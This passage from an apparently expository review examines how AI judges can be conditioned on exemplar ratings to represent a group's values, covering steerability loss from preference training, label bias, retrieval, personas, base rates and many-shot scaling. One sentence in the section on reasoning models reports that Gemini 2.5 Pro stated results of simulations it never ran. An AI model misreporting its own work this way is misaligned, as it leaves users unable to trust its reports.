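where π_base is the model before this training, r is the reward, and β is larger when the training does less to keep the model close to its starting point. If one view earns Δ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in its favor by e^(βΔ). Suppose the two start out equally likely and Δ is only 0.1. With β = 20 the favored view ends up at 88%, and with β = 50 at 99.3%. A slim majority among the raters who supplied the feedback can be enough to create such a gap.

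Dierking and colleagues then deliberately trained models toward one side of a value dispute. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 each learned to choose, for example, the individualist answer over the collectivist one. At intervals during training, the researchers described one side's principle and instructed the model to follow it. All three models could follow either side at first, but they became steadily worse at following the side they were trained against. They also became worse at this on questions about work and family, which the training data didn't cover. Two kinds of preference training, on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, had the same effect.

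Steering might fail because a model won't give the other side's answer or because it can't tell which answer that is. The researchers asked the models which of the two answers expressed the described principle, and the models usually got this wrong on the questions where steering failed. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Some further training on these recognition questions raised Llama's steerability from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between near-identical tasks.

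This training was far more one-sided than any company's chat training, and the researchers steered with descriptions of principles instead of exemplars. Their results are therefore direct evidence about steering with a written statement of values, but only indirect evidence about steering with past judgments. Still, a judge that can't recognize which reply a collectivist would prefer is unlikely to learn this from a collectivist's ratings. Steerability declined later when the models answered in their own words than when they gave one-letter verdicts, and some models could still argue for a side whose option they no longer chose. A test that collects only one-letter verdicts may therefore make a judge look less steerable than it is.

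### Training a model to follow its exemplars

The winning system in the competition on annotator disagreement used a simple remedy called Spectrum Tuning. Each training text describes a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, then gives a series of inputs and outputs in random order. The model trains on predicting only the outputs. It has only the description to guide its first prediction, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. For later predictions, it does best by using the earlier outputs. A fifth of the texts omit the description, so the model also learns to predict from examples alone. Training starts from the base model and makes one pass through about 39,000 sequences.

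On five multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the Spectrum versions of the three models had a lower loss than the base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed much less, improving in three comparisons, falling in two and staying about the same in ten. The method therefore mostly restores a base model's steerability and improves on its probabilities. Without exemplars, the Spectrum versions also came closer than the instruction-tuned versions to real opinion distributions, both on the book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected and on international opinion.

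Much of the benefit of exemplars may come from training on series of examples, rather than from the diverse opinion data. Training on an equal amount of ordinary ability tasks in the same format gave the same loss on the steering tasks as training on the diverse data, and accuracy was within a percent. The diverse data helped mainly with matching distributions and producing varied answers.

Developers don't have to start from a base model either. Applying Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models gave a loss only 8% higher than the standard recipe's, compared with 162% higher for the same models without it. But Spectrum models do worse than instruction-tuned ones on general abilities, which matters if the judge has to follow a long argument or check a calculation before applying anyone's values.

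### Reasoning and frontier models

The largest model in the Spectrum Tuning comparison has 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models because the companies don't offer the base versions. The 2026 tests of stronger models measure related skills, and their results are more encouraging.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models a set of invented protein classes, the prior probability of each, and the probability of every experimental result under each class. The models had to update their probabilities after each experiment. Without reasoning first, all five models were far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. With reasoning, the recent models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian calculator. When the calculation had no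 exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run, but it succeeded once it could execute code.

In that test, the prompt gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Nobody can tell an AI judge how likely a churchgoer is to rate a given reply "fairly" objectionable, so the judge has to estimate it. Reasoning fixes the arithmetic of updating, but in Amin and colleagues' experiments it often worsened models' estimates of what a group thinks.

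Some later training weakens a model's priors. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much models rely on general word frequencies, even late in a long text. Training smaller models on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut this reliance by 50–79% in three pairs of models, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems cut it by 2.5–47%. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) finds that examples help large models most on pictures that contradict what they learned to expect, and that these models still improve between 16 and 32 examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are better than open-weight models at applying a structure that appears only in the prompt. These studies concern word frequencies, pictures and abstract structures, though, and companies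 have much more reason to train firm expectations about moral views.

### Verdicts that only look like the group's

A judge's ratings can move toward a group's ratings without the judge learning anything about the group's values. The toy formula is an example, because it only counts approvals and never uses the content of a reply. A judge that worked this way would match the group's overall strictness but be useless for ranking two replies.

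*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the labels in examples can influence a model's answers. Six base models with up to 8 billion parameters classified short descriptions as dog or cat. Given eight examples with balanced labels, they classified 51–86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on the dog descriptions fell to 12% or less in every model. One example labeled "dog" raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%. In a small Llama model, the middle layers still contained the right answer, but the later layers overrode it.

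Lenient groups are most at risk from this. If churchgoers find 95% of a chatbot's replies "not at all" objectionable, eight randomly chosen exemplars will all have that label 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The judge might then pass a reply that would outrage them. With a hundred exemplars, the chance that all have that label falls to 0.6%. Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness when Liu gave them plain text. The usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in one Llama model, but its effect varied between model families.

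Liu argues that the Bayesian account can't explain this, since random nonsense labels should be uninformative. Yet when the examples had varied nonsense words as labels, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The argument isn't convincing, because eight lines that end in nonsense are excellent evidence that the ninth will too, even though the labels carry no information about dogs. The result does show that a model learns which answers are in use before it learns what they depend on, so a judge may never use a rating that is missing from its exemplars.

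*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) finds label bias in judges, where an unbalanced set of exemplars can inflate verdicts but doesn't deflate them. If this also holds for value judgments, exemplars will convey a group's leniency more easily than its strictness. The usual correction is calibration, which estimates the judge's leaning from its response to an empty item such as "N/A" and adjusts its probabilities to cancel that leaning. For a judge that represents a group, this can remove too much, because the exemplars should also convey how strict the group is in general.

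The wording of the exemplars can also mislead a judge even if the labels are balanced. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) had an older model, GPT-J, sort news articles into world, sports, business and technology. Their prompts had the same labels in the same order, but the example articles leaned toward different subjects. When the examples leaned toward business, the model gave "business" an average probability of 34%, though that was the correct label for only a quarter of the test articles. When they leaned toward technology, the average for "business" fell to 27%. The researchers call this a demonstration shortcut, meaning that the model relies on what it associates with the examples' text instead of learning how the text relates to the labels.

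The correction hides each example's label in turn and has the model predict it from the other examples, once with the example's words in order and once with them shuffled. The average of these predictions estimates how the wording sways the model, and dividing the model's probabilities by that average reduces the effect. Across 27 datasets, this raised the scores of Llama 2 models by 23% on average. All the models tested are several years old, and smaller models are more easily swayed by wording.

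A prompt about baptisms and prenuptial agreements may reveal to the churchgoers' judge that the raters are religious before it reads any ratings. That inference is reasonable, and *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* proves that the inputs of examples can be informative on their own. But a judge that relies only on this inference is in effect using a group label, with all the faults of a label. Liu repeated a well-known 2022 result by Min and colleagues that random labels on the examples barely reduce accuracy on ordinary classification tasks. The model can already give the right answers on those tasks, so ignoring the labels does little harm. When the task is to judge values, the labels are the raters' judgments, and a judge that ignored them would lose the only part of the prompt that records what churchgoers think.

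Accuracy alone can't rule this out, or show whether the judge copied the rating of the most similar exemplar. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) points out that copying from one similar example and combining several usually give the same answer, so only a test where their predictions differ can tell them apart. For churchgoers, such a test could use a new reply that closely resembles one they disliked but lacks the feature they objected to. Swapping in another group's ratings, the control suggested earlier for the book exemplars, would show whether the judge uses the ratings at all.

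## Choosing which judgments go into the prompt

A developer with more churchgoers' ratings than a prompt can hold must choose whose ratings to show, which replies those ratings should cover, whether to add the raters' reasons, how many of each rating to include, and how to arrange them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these choices. Its evidence is unusually direct because its models compared pairs of chatbot replies, as AI judges often do when they supply training feedback.

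### The right person's judgments

Thirty-two professional annotators compared replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, choosing the first reply, the second or "neutral". For each task, 21 annotators made 100 comparisons each, for 4,200 judgments in all. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier, all well behind today's best) then predicted 60 of each annotator's judgments. The prompts contained one, two, four or eight examples from the annotator's other 40. The judge first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference. If it predicted one, it then used a second prompt to predict which reply the annotator would prefer.

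Accuracy on harmlessness averaged 0.480 across every combination of model, number of exemplars and type of exemplar, compared with 0.452 for the unconditioned judge. Accuracy on helpfulness averaged 0.510, compared with 0.496. Random guessing would give 0.333.

He and colleagues also checked whether it mattered whose exemplars the judge saw, by scoring predictions based on other annotators' exemplars against the target annotator's judgments. The right person's exemplars gave an accuracy of 0.477 on harmlessness, compared with 0.450 for other people's. On helpfulness the figures were 0.515 and 0.471. (This check covers only comparisons that several annotators had judged, so the averages differ slightly from those above.)

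| Task and source of exemplars | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, own | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.496 | 0.501 |
| Harmlessness, others' | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.454 | 0.460 |
| Helpfulness, own | 0.496 | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.525 |
| Helpfulness, others' | 0.456 | 0.473 | 0.474 | 0.483 |

On harmlessness, the advantage of using the right person's exemplars grew from nothing to about four points as exemplars were added, as expected if the judge is gradually learning about that person. On helpfulness, the advantage was already four points with one exemplar and hardly changed after that. A little of the helpfulness advantage may come from the researchers' removal of the "neutral" option for two annotators who almost never chose it. Still, the advantage was positive for 20 of the 21 annotators on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. Accuracy with the right person's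 exemplars levelled off after four exemplars on both tasks.

A much simpler method, always predicting each annotator's most common answer, would score about 0.50 on harmlessness and 0.47 on helpfulness. Neither figure differs reliably from the judge's average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with eight exemplars that included the annotators' reasons, reaching 0.581 on harmlessness and 0.558 on helpfulness. Some of that lead is probably luck, because this was among the best of 64 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, only three combinations beat their own unconditioned judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

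He and colleagues also point to the comparisons on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges correctly predicted 37% of the annotators' answers in these cases on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness, while a method that follows the majority would get none right. But guessing at random among the three possible answers would get 33%, so the swap of exemplars is much better evidence that the judge learned something about individuals.

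A judge that always guesses the most common answer is useless for training feedback because it gives every pair of replies the same verdict. Another judge with the same accuracy can still be useful if its errors are spread across answers and it sometimes identifies the better reply.

### Similar items or a random sample

The developer must also choose which of a person's ratings to include in the prompt. A random sample of a churchgoer's ratings may include few that are relevant to a new reply about living together. Retrieval selects the most relevant ratings for each new item. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar topics get similar numbers. The developer then uses the person's ratings of the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the new text.

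Ignatev and colleagues compared the two approaches in the Leonardelli and colleagues competition, with ten exemplars per prompt. Their retrieval method adds exemplars one at a time, each time choosing the text x with the highest value of

0.7 × s(q, x) − 0.3 × max s(x, x′),

where s is the similarity of two texts, q is the new item, and x′ ranges over the exemplars already chosen. The second term keeps the method from filling the prompt with near-copies of one text. The alternative was a random sample that kept the annotator's usual proportions of each label.

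Switching from sampling to retrieval changed no error rate by more than 0.02 on any dataset. Retrieval made all three models slightly better at predicting individuals' irony labels (GPT-4o's error fell from 0.300 to 0.294) and paraphrase ratings, but the results on sarcasm and inference were mixed.

Ignatev and colleagues had expected trouble with retrieval, because embeddings mostly capture topic and vocabulary, while people may judge by something else. Suppose a churchgoer dislikes a reply that recommends a prenuptial agreement because it treats a vow as provisional. That judgment might be the most informative exemplar for a new reply about skipping a baptism, but retrieval would probably select one about a harmless reply on where to buy a christening gown.

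Sorensen and Choi won the competition with randomly chosen exemplars, but they also trained their model, so their win doesn't show that random choice is better. They list this as an open question. With a fixed random sample, the developer can process the shared part of the prompt once and reuse it for every new item, which is harder when the exemplars change from item to item.

### When retrieval should win

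In *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) find that retrieval makes a much bigger difference in their experiments, and they work out mathematically when it should help. They treat the model as a simple voter that predicts a yes-or-no label from the labels of the closest exemplars. The target is the person or group the judge should represent, and the pool is the set of ratings that retrieval searches.

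The pool is useful for an item only if its members lean the same way as the target, and strongly enough. Let η_Q be the probability that the target objects to an item, and η_P the probability that a member of the pool does. The relative signal strength is

(η_P − ½) / (η_Q − ½),

or zero if the two lean in opposite directions. If churchgoers object to a reply with probability 0.80 and the pool with probability 0.65, the signal strength is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. If the pool's probability is 0.40, it is zero.

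The bound uses three quantities. The pool's signal strength is at least κ on all but a share ε of new items, and λ limits how much more or less often any kind of item appears in the pool than among the new items. R is the error rate of a method f, and R* is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve. Zhu and colleagues prove that

R_Q(f) − R*_Q ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × (R_P(f) − R*_P).

The avoidable error on the target is at most ε, the share of items on which the pool is unreliable, plus a multiple of the avoidable error in predicting the pool. Collecting more ratings from the pool can shrink the second term but not ε.

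They then compare how quickly the error falls as the number of exemplars n grows:

Random sample of the target's own judgments: error ≤ C × n^(−r × 2α/(2α+1))

Retrieval from a large pool: error ≤ ε + C′ × (λ²/κ^(β+1)) × n^(−r), where r = (β+1)/2.

C and C′ are constants. A larger α means that opinions change more gradually between similar items, and a larger β means that fewer items divide people almost evenly. If α and β are both 1, using eight times as many exemplars divides the bound for random sampling by four and the second term of the bound for retrieval by eight. If α is 0.25 instead, so that opinions change sharply between similar items, the same increase only halves the bound for random sampling. Extra exemplars help less under random sampling because most of them are too far from the new item to be useful, while every retrieved exemplar is close to it. For retrieval to work, the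 pool has to be much larger than the number of exemplars in the prompt. In a simulation with 64 exemplars, retrieval's error stopped falling once the pool reached roughly 500 to 1,000 items.

No method that uses only the pool can guarantee removing the error from unreliable items. Suppose the pool splits evenly on a tenth of all replies, while churchgoers are unanimous about each of them. The pool's ratings don't show which side the churchgoers are on, so any such method can do no better than guessing and will get half of these replies wrong on average. That leaves an error of 5%, or ε/2, however large the pool becomes.

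A mismatched pool therefore matters more as the prompt gets longer. In simulations where the pool's judgments were the opposite of the target's on a share of the items, retrieval with 16 exemplars beat random sampling of the target's own judgments until that share reached about 40%. With 512 exemplars, retrieval stopped beating random sampling at about 8%, because random sampling was already very accurate with that many exemplars.

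### Whose ratings the search covers

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on people's ratings of the sentiment of sentences, from very negative to very positive. Annotators gave different labels about 40% of the time. The training data contained 59,235 ratings by 1,481 people, and they predicted new ratings by 878 annotators. The table shows the share of these new ratings that Qwen3.5 4B predicted incorrectly. The first column uses a random sample of the annotator's own ratings, and the other four use retrieval from different pools.

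| Exemplars | Own, random | Own, retrieved | Own and 100 others' | Everyone's | Only others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.535 | 0.633 |
| 8 | 0.481 | 0.169 | 0.225 | 0.504 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.348 | 0.098 | 0.162 | 0.491 | 0.615 |
| 32 | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.142 | 0.480 | 0.619 |

With four exemplars, retrieving from the annotator's own ratings halved the error. Adding 100 other people's ratings to the pool did little harm with few exemplars, but by 32 exemplars, retrieving from the mixed pool did worse than randomly sampling the annotator's own ratings. Retrieving from everyone's ratings left the error near 50% regardless of the number of exemplars. A larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, cut the error to 0.118 with four exemplars from the annotator's own ratings, but its error was still 0.619 with only other people's ratings.

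These gains probably overstate what retrieval would do for a judge. The error with random exemplars falls suspiciously fast between 16 and 32. Nearly every annotator had 40 ratings to sample from. Suppose only one of those 40 is enough to predict the new rating. Random prompts with 4, 8, 16 and 32 exemplars would then include it 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the time. If the error is 0.60 without that rating and 0.07 with it, the expected errors are 0.55, 0.49, 0.39 and 0.18, fairly close to the measured ones. This suggests that many test sentences had a very close match among the annotator's own ratings, and that the model could more or less copy its label. A new chatbot reply will seldom have such a match. The lack of close matches might also explain why retrieval made so little difference for Ignatev and colleagues.

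The prompts also didn't show who had made each rating, so the model couldn't give the target annotator's ratings more weight. Marking that annotator's ratings might make a mixed pool less harmful, but this experiment didn't test that.

For a developer who wants the opinion of churchgoers as a group, other churchgoers' ratings belong in the pool. Filling gaps with ratings from the general public is risky, because the topics on which churchgoers have rated few replies may be the ones on which they differ most from everyone else.

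### Reasons and interface logs

He and colleagues tried adding two kinds of information to each judgment, an interface log and the annotator's reasons. The log recorded the annotator's mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. To give their reasons, annotators later watched a replay of their own screen and explained their thinking aloud. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and all numbers of exemplars.

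| What each exemplar contains | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Judgment and log | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Judgment and reasons | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| Judgment, log and reasons | 0.469 | 0.510 |

Including reasons in the prompt gave the best results on both tasks, although the advantage over judgments alone was statistically reliable only on helpfulness. Adding logs lowered accuracy, even when the prompt also included reasons. It is hard to infer values from a long list of cursor positions, and He and colleagues suggest that a summary, such as how long the annotator spent on each reply, might work better.

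A judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took another four and a half to five minutes, so a developer could collect about six judgments without reasons in the time it takes to collect one with reasons. Adding the extra judgments to the prompt might not help much, since accuracy levelled off after four shots, but they could come from more members of the group or give retrieval more to search. The experiment didn't compare these two uses of the same amount of time.

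Adding the annotators' short written explanations to the prompt had mixed results on the competition data. In Ignatev and colleagues' tests, it lowered GPT-4o's error in predicting individuals by 0.01 on the paraphrase task and 0.02 on the inference task. Llama 3.1 70B's error on the inference task rose, from 0.22 to 0.25 with label-based sampling. Each test set had only 50 items, so differences this small may be noise. Sorensen and Choi also included the explanations in their prompts but didn't test their effect.

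The results may be weak partly because a single explanation reveals more about the text than about the person who wrote the explanation. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of four annotators had written an explanation for the inference task. Given one label and explanation, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 such pairs from the same annotator, it was right 96% of the time. However, the classifier could use writing habits as well as reasoning, and writing habits are of little use to a judge.

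### A written summary alongside the examples

The developer can also have a model summarize a person's judgments and put the summary in the prompt, with or without the original judgments. Chen and colleagues compared these options using 50 explained judgments per annotator. On inference, Qwen3 4B predicted 47.2% of labels correctly with no history, 49.2% with a summary, 53.5% with the judgments and 54.5% with both. On paraphrase, the judgments reduced the average error from 2.5 steps to 1.7, while the summary alone didn't reduce it. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B did worse on paraphrase with any of these additions than with no history. The summaries seem to have left out much of what mattered, unlike the written value profiles described earlier, which kept most of the information for a specially trained model.

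In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate version for judges that choose between two chatbot replies. The model predicts which reply a person preferred and explains why. The method discards wrong predictions, then tries ten sets of the remaining examples and keeps the set that helps the model best predict some of the person's other choices. The model writes a persona in plain prose from these examples and explanations. The method then repeats the search with the persona in the prompt to find the examples for the final prompt.

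The researchers tested this on 89 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and 378 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's preferences about chatbots. They kept only pairs of replies on which five AI judges tended to disagree, so even good methods score low. The table gives accuracy in percent for two Llama models.

| Prompt | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
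|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographics | – | – | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |

The margin of error is about 4 points on Arena and 1.2 on PRISM. For the larger model, the examples account for the whole gain, and adding the persona doesn't help. The smaller model did better with persona-writing instructions that the researchers had refined using the larger one, reaching 61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM with persona and examples together. The full method also improved 12 of 14 results with other models, including recent ones from Google, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly on Arena, from 68.1% to 66.4%.

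The personas may add little because they are fairly generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. A model judged that the 70B model's personas matched the right person's statement 56% of the time, but also matched a random participant's 46–47% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen examples, so it isn't clear how much careful selection contributes. The median Arena user had made only seven choices, which leaves very few for comparing the ten sets. Suppose two choices are available, and each set has a 55% chance of predicting each one correctly. Any one set then gets both right about 30% of the time. If the sets' results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten gets both right, so the winning set may have won by luck.

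Discarding wrong guesses is a more serious problem when the aim is to represent unusual values. In the first round, the model guesses without knowing anything about the person, so the method tends to keep the choices a typical user would also have made. If a churchgoer rejects a reply that most people like, the method is likely to discard the most informative example of her values. The second round can recover such examples only if the persona already contains enough information to predict them.

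### Balanced labels or natural proportions

He and colleagues balanced the labels of their exemplars, so where possible half the exemplars in the first step were "neutral" and half showed a preference. Balancing ensures that the judge sees every answer and keeps it from simply copying the most common label. But it also hides the base rate, which is how often the person or group gives each answer.

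Suppose churchgoers object to 10% of a chatbot's replies, and the wording of a new reply is twice as typical of replies they object to as of replies they accept. The odds that they object are 2 × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.22, a probability of 18%. If half of the exemplars are objections and the judge takes this as the base rate, the odds become 2 × (0.5/0.5) = 2, a probability of 67%. In general, if the true share of objections is π and the share in the prompt is s, the judge's odds are too high by a factor of

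[s/(1 − s)] / [π/(1 − π)],

which is 9 in this example.

The error multiplies the odds for every reply by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of two replies the judge rates as more objectionable. It therefore matters little if the judge only ranks replies for training. But a judge that blocks any reply with more than a 50% probability of being objectionable would block many that churchgoers accept, and its estimates of how the group's opinions are distributed would be far off.

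A developer who knows the true base rate can divide the odds by this factor. The correction is exact only if the judge fully adopts the proportions in the prompt, and the judges tested by He and colleagues didn't. Annotators chose "neutral" in 44% of the harmlessness comparisons, while the unconditioned judges did so in at most 2%. Balanced exemplars raised the judges' share only to between 10% and 20%, depending on the model. It is therefore safer to estimate the correction from ratings that are not in the prompt.

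In that experiment, balance happened to be close to the average annotator's habits on harmlessness, but it hid the differences between annotators. Someone who chooses "neutral" 80% of the time and someone who chooses it 10% of the time would both appear to choose it half the time. This habit seems fairly stable, since the ten people who did both tasks chose "neutral" at similar rates on each (r = 0.73). A method that always guesses a person's most common answer uses exactly the information that balancing removes, which may partly explain why the judges struggled to beat it.

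Sampling examples by label, in natural proportions, worked fairly well for Ignatev and colleagues. The models' predicted opinion distributions were closer to the real ones than with retrieval in eight of nine comparisons on sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. For GPT-4o on sarcasm, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.84 steps to 0.79. On irony, which has only two labels, all three models did slightly worse than with retrieval. The researchers think the method helps because models mostly stay within the range of labels shown in the prompt.

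The same tendency can make a judge miss rare answers. Ignatev and colleagues' procedure drops any label that an annotator used only once. If a churchgoer rated just one reply "very" objectionable, the procedure would leave that rating out of the prompt, and the judge might never predict "very" for other replies. With a small prompt, a developer could deliberately include a few rare ratings, then adjust the judge's predicted probabilities to account for their overrepresentation.

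### The order of the exemplars

None of these experiments compared different orders of the same judgments. The best evidence on order is the coin-flip test described earlier, in which models gave recent flips more weight than old ones. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by 0.88. Suppose a prompt has five ratings of "very" followed by five of "not at all". If the same factor applied, the last five ratings would carry 65% of the total weight. With the instruction-tuned version's factor of 0.47, they would carry 98%, and the judge would treat an evenly divided group as almost unanimous. A judge may discount ratings of replies less steeply than coin flips, but grouping exemplars by label is easy to avoid.

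Shuffling the exemplars removes any consistent bias of this kind, but a single shuffle can still produce a bad order by chance. Selection can also produce a bad set of exemplars by chance, and He and colleagues drew each set only once. For one harmlessness annotator, average accuracy went from 0.30 with one exemplar to 0.44 with two, 0.78 with four and 0.61 with eight. A developer can reduce both risks by running the judge on several samples in different orders and averaging its probabilities, though each sample needs a separate run. With retrieval, putting the most similar exemplar last might also help, since a judge that favors recent text would give it the most weight.

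## How the gain changes with the number of examples

Most of the judges described so far were given fewer than 40 examples, but today's context windows can hold thousands. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy can keep rising past a thousand examples. In tests of judges, it has often levelled off within ten examples, and there is very little evidence on how well judges predict a group's opinions when given more than a few dozen.

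### Tasks with a right answer

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues began the systematic study of very long prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), they found substantial gains from hundreds or even thousands of examples. According to *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they also found that large numbers of examples could overcome model biases that a handful could not. This second finding matters more for judges, and it is what the earlier formula for firm priors would predict.

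*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models sort short texts, such as questions to a bank, into categories. It used five datasets with 6 to 151 categories each. For a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to 80,000-token prompts, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by 50.8 points at most.

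A judge with a four-step scale shouldn't expect gains like these, because many of the extra examples probably helped by showing categories the model hadn't seen yet. If 151 categories are equally common, n random examples show on average

151 × (1 − (150/151)ⁿ)

of them. That is about 10 categories after 10 examples, 73 after 100 and practically all of them after 1,000. A few exemplars are enough to show all four steps of the churchgoers' scale, unless one of the answers is rare.

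Stronger models also stopped improving after fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from the dataset with 151 categories. Accuracy rose at first, partly because the models stopped inventing categories, but soon levelled off. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 stopped improving even earlier. On one radiology report labelling task, its accuracy peaked at 94.8% with eight examples. On another, it stayed between 95.9% and 96.0% regardless of the number of examples.

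Bertsch and colleagues think that long prompts help mainly because the model can look up the examples most like the new item. They tested this by letting each example draw only on nearby examples, while the new item could still draw on all of them, and accuracy barely changed. Accuracy should have fallen more if the model had been working out a general rule from all the examples together. The explanation also fits the lookup heads that Gao and Gao traced in smaller models. It implies that adding an example helps when it resembles the new item more closely than the examples already in the prompt do.

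Lookup works much worse on tables of numbers. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on datasets from fields such as finance and biology. Each example was a labeled row of values, and the researchers removed the column names so that the models couldn't rely on general knowledge. They compared the language models with two standard statistical methods that learned from the same number of rows: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbor method, which copies the labels of the most similar rows. The table shows accuracy in percent.

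| Examples | Random forest | Nearest neighbors | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.1 | 55.3 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| 128 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| 512 | 77.7 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

The random forest gained 18.6 points between 8 and 512 examples, while GPT-5 mini gained 4.7 and o3-mini gained 1.8. The random forest's gain shows that the extra examples contained useful information. A researcher who saw only the other two results might have concluded that they contained little.

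The last column shows that training can remove much of this limit. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on about three million artificial tasks in the same format, with up to 1,024 examples each, which doubled the model's gain from 8.3 points to 16.9. Spectrum Tuning improved the use of past ratings in a similar way. The two OpenAI models are small and more than a year old, so the leading models may do better even without such training.

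Predicting churchgoers' ratings falls between these two kinds of task. A judge can recognize that two replies are both about living together before marriage, just as it can recognize that two questions are both about a lost bank card. But the churchgoers' rating may depend on several features together, such as whether the couple is engaged, whether there are children, and how firmly the reply recommends moving in. An example on the same subject doesn't show the judge how these features combine.

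### Judges given more examples

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o grade another model's answers to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10, using up to 512 exemplars. Each exemplar was a different problem and answer, with a grade and a reason that a model had written. Without exemplars, GPT-4o's grades differed between two rounds on nearly half the answers. Its grades became more consistent with more exemplars, but the improvement stopped by 256. Adding problems and answers without grades made almost no difference.

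A judge can become more consistent without grading better. If most of the exemplars have a grade of 9, a judge that drifts toward 9 will grade more consistently even if it becomes worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o compare the evaluations it wrote with and without exemplars. It preferred the ones written with exemplars, and the preference was still growing at 512 exemplars. However, GPT-4o was rating its own work, and there were no human grades for comparison. The experiment shows that hundreds of exemplars can make a judge more consistent, which is useful for training feedback, but it can't show whether they would move the judge toward anyone's values.

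A test with real people was much less encouraging. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) had 21 computer scientists try a personalized research assistant. The assistant inferred each person's interests from papers they had chosen, suggested ways to tailor its answer, and wrote a report. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its outputs. Four judges then predicted whether a participant had liked or disliked particular outputs, using the same material the participant had seen.

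For every disliked output, the test included two that the same person had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that. Giving them three or six examples instead of none didn't help.

Six examples may be too few, but examples are also unlikely to help much on this task. People often complained that the assistant had misdescribed their field, such as by using the wrong technical terms. Knowing that someone disliked one such description doesn't help a judge determine whether the next one is accurate. Churchgoers' objections to one reply should be a better guide to their objections to another, because many of them can come from the same values.

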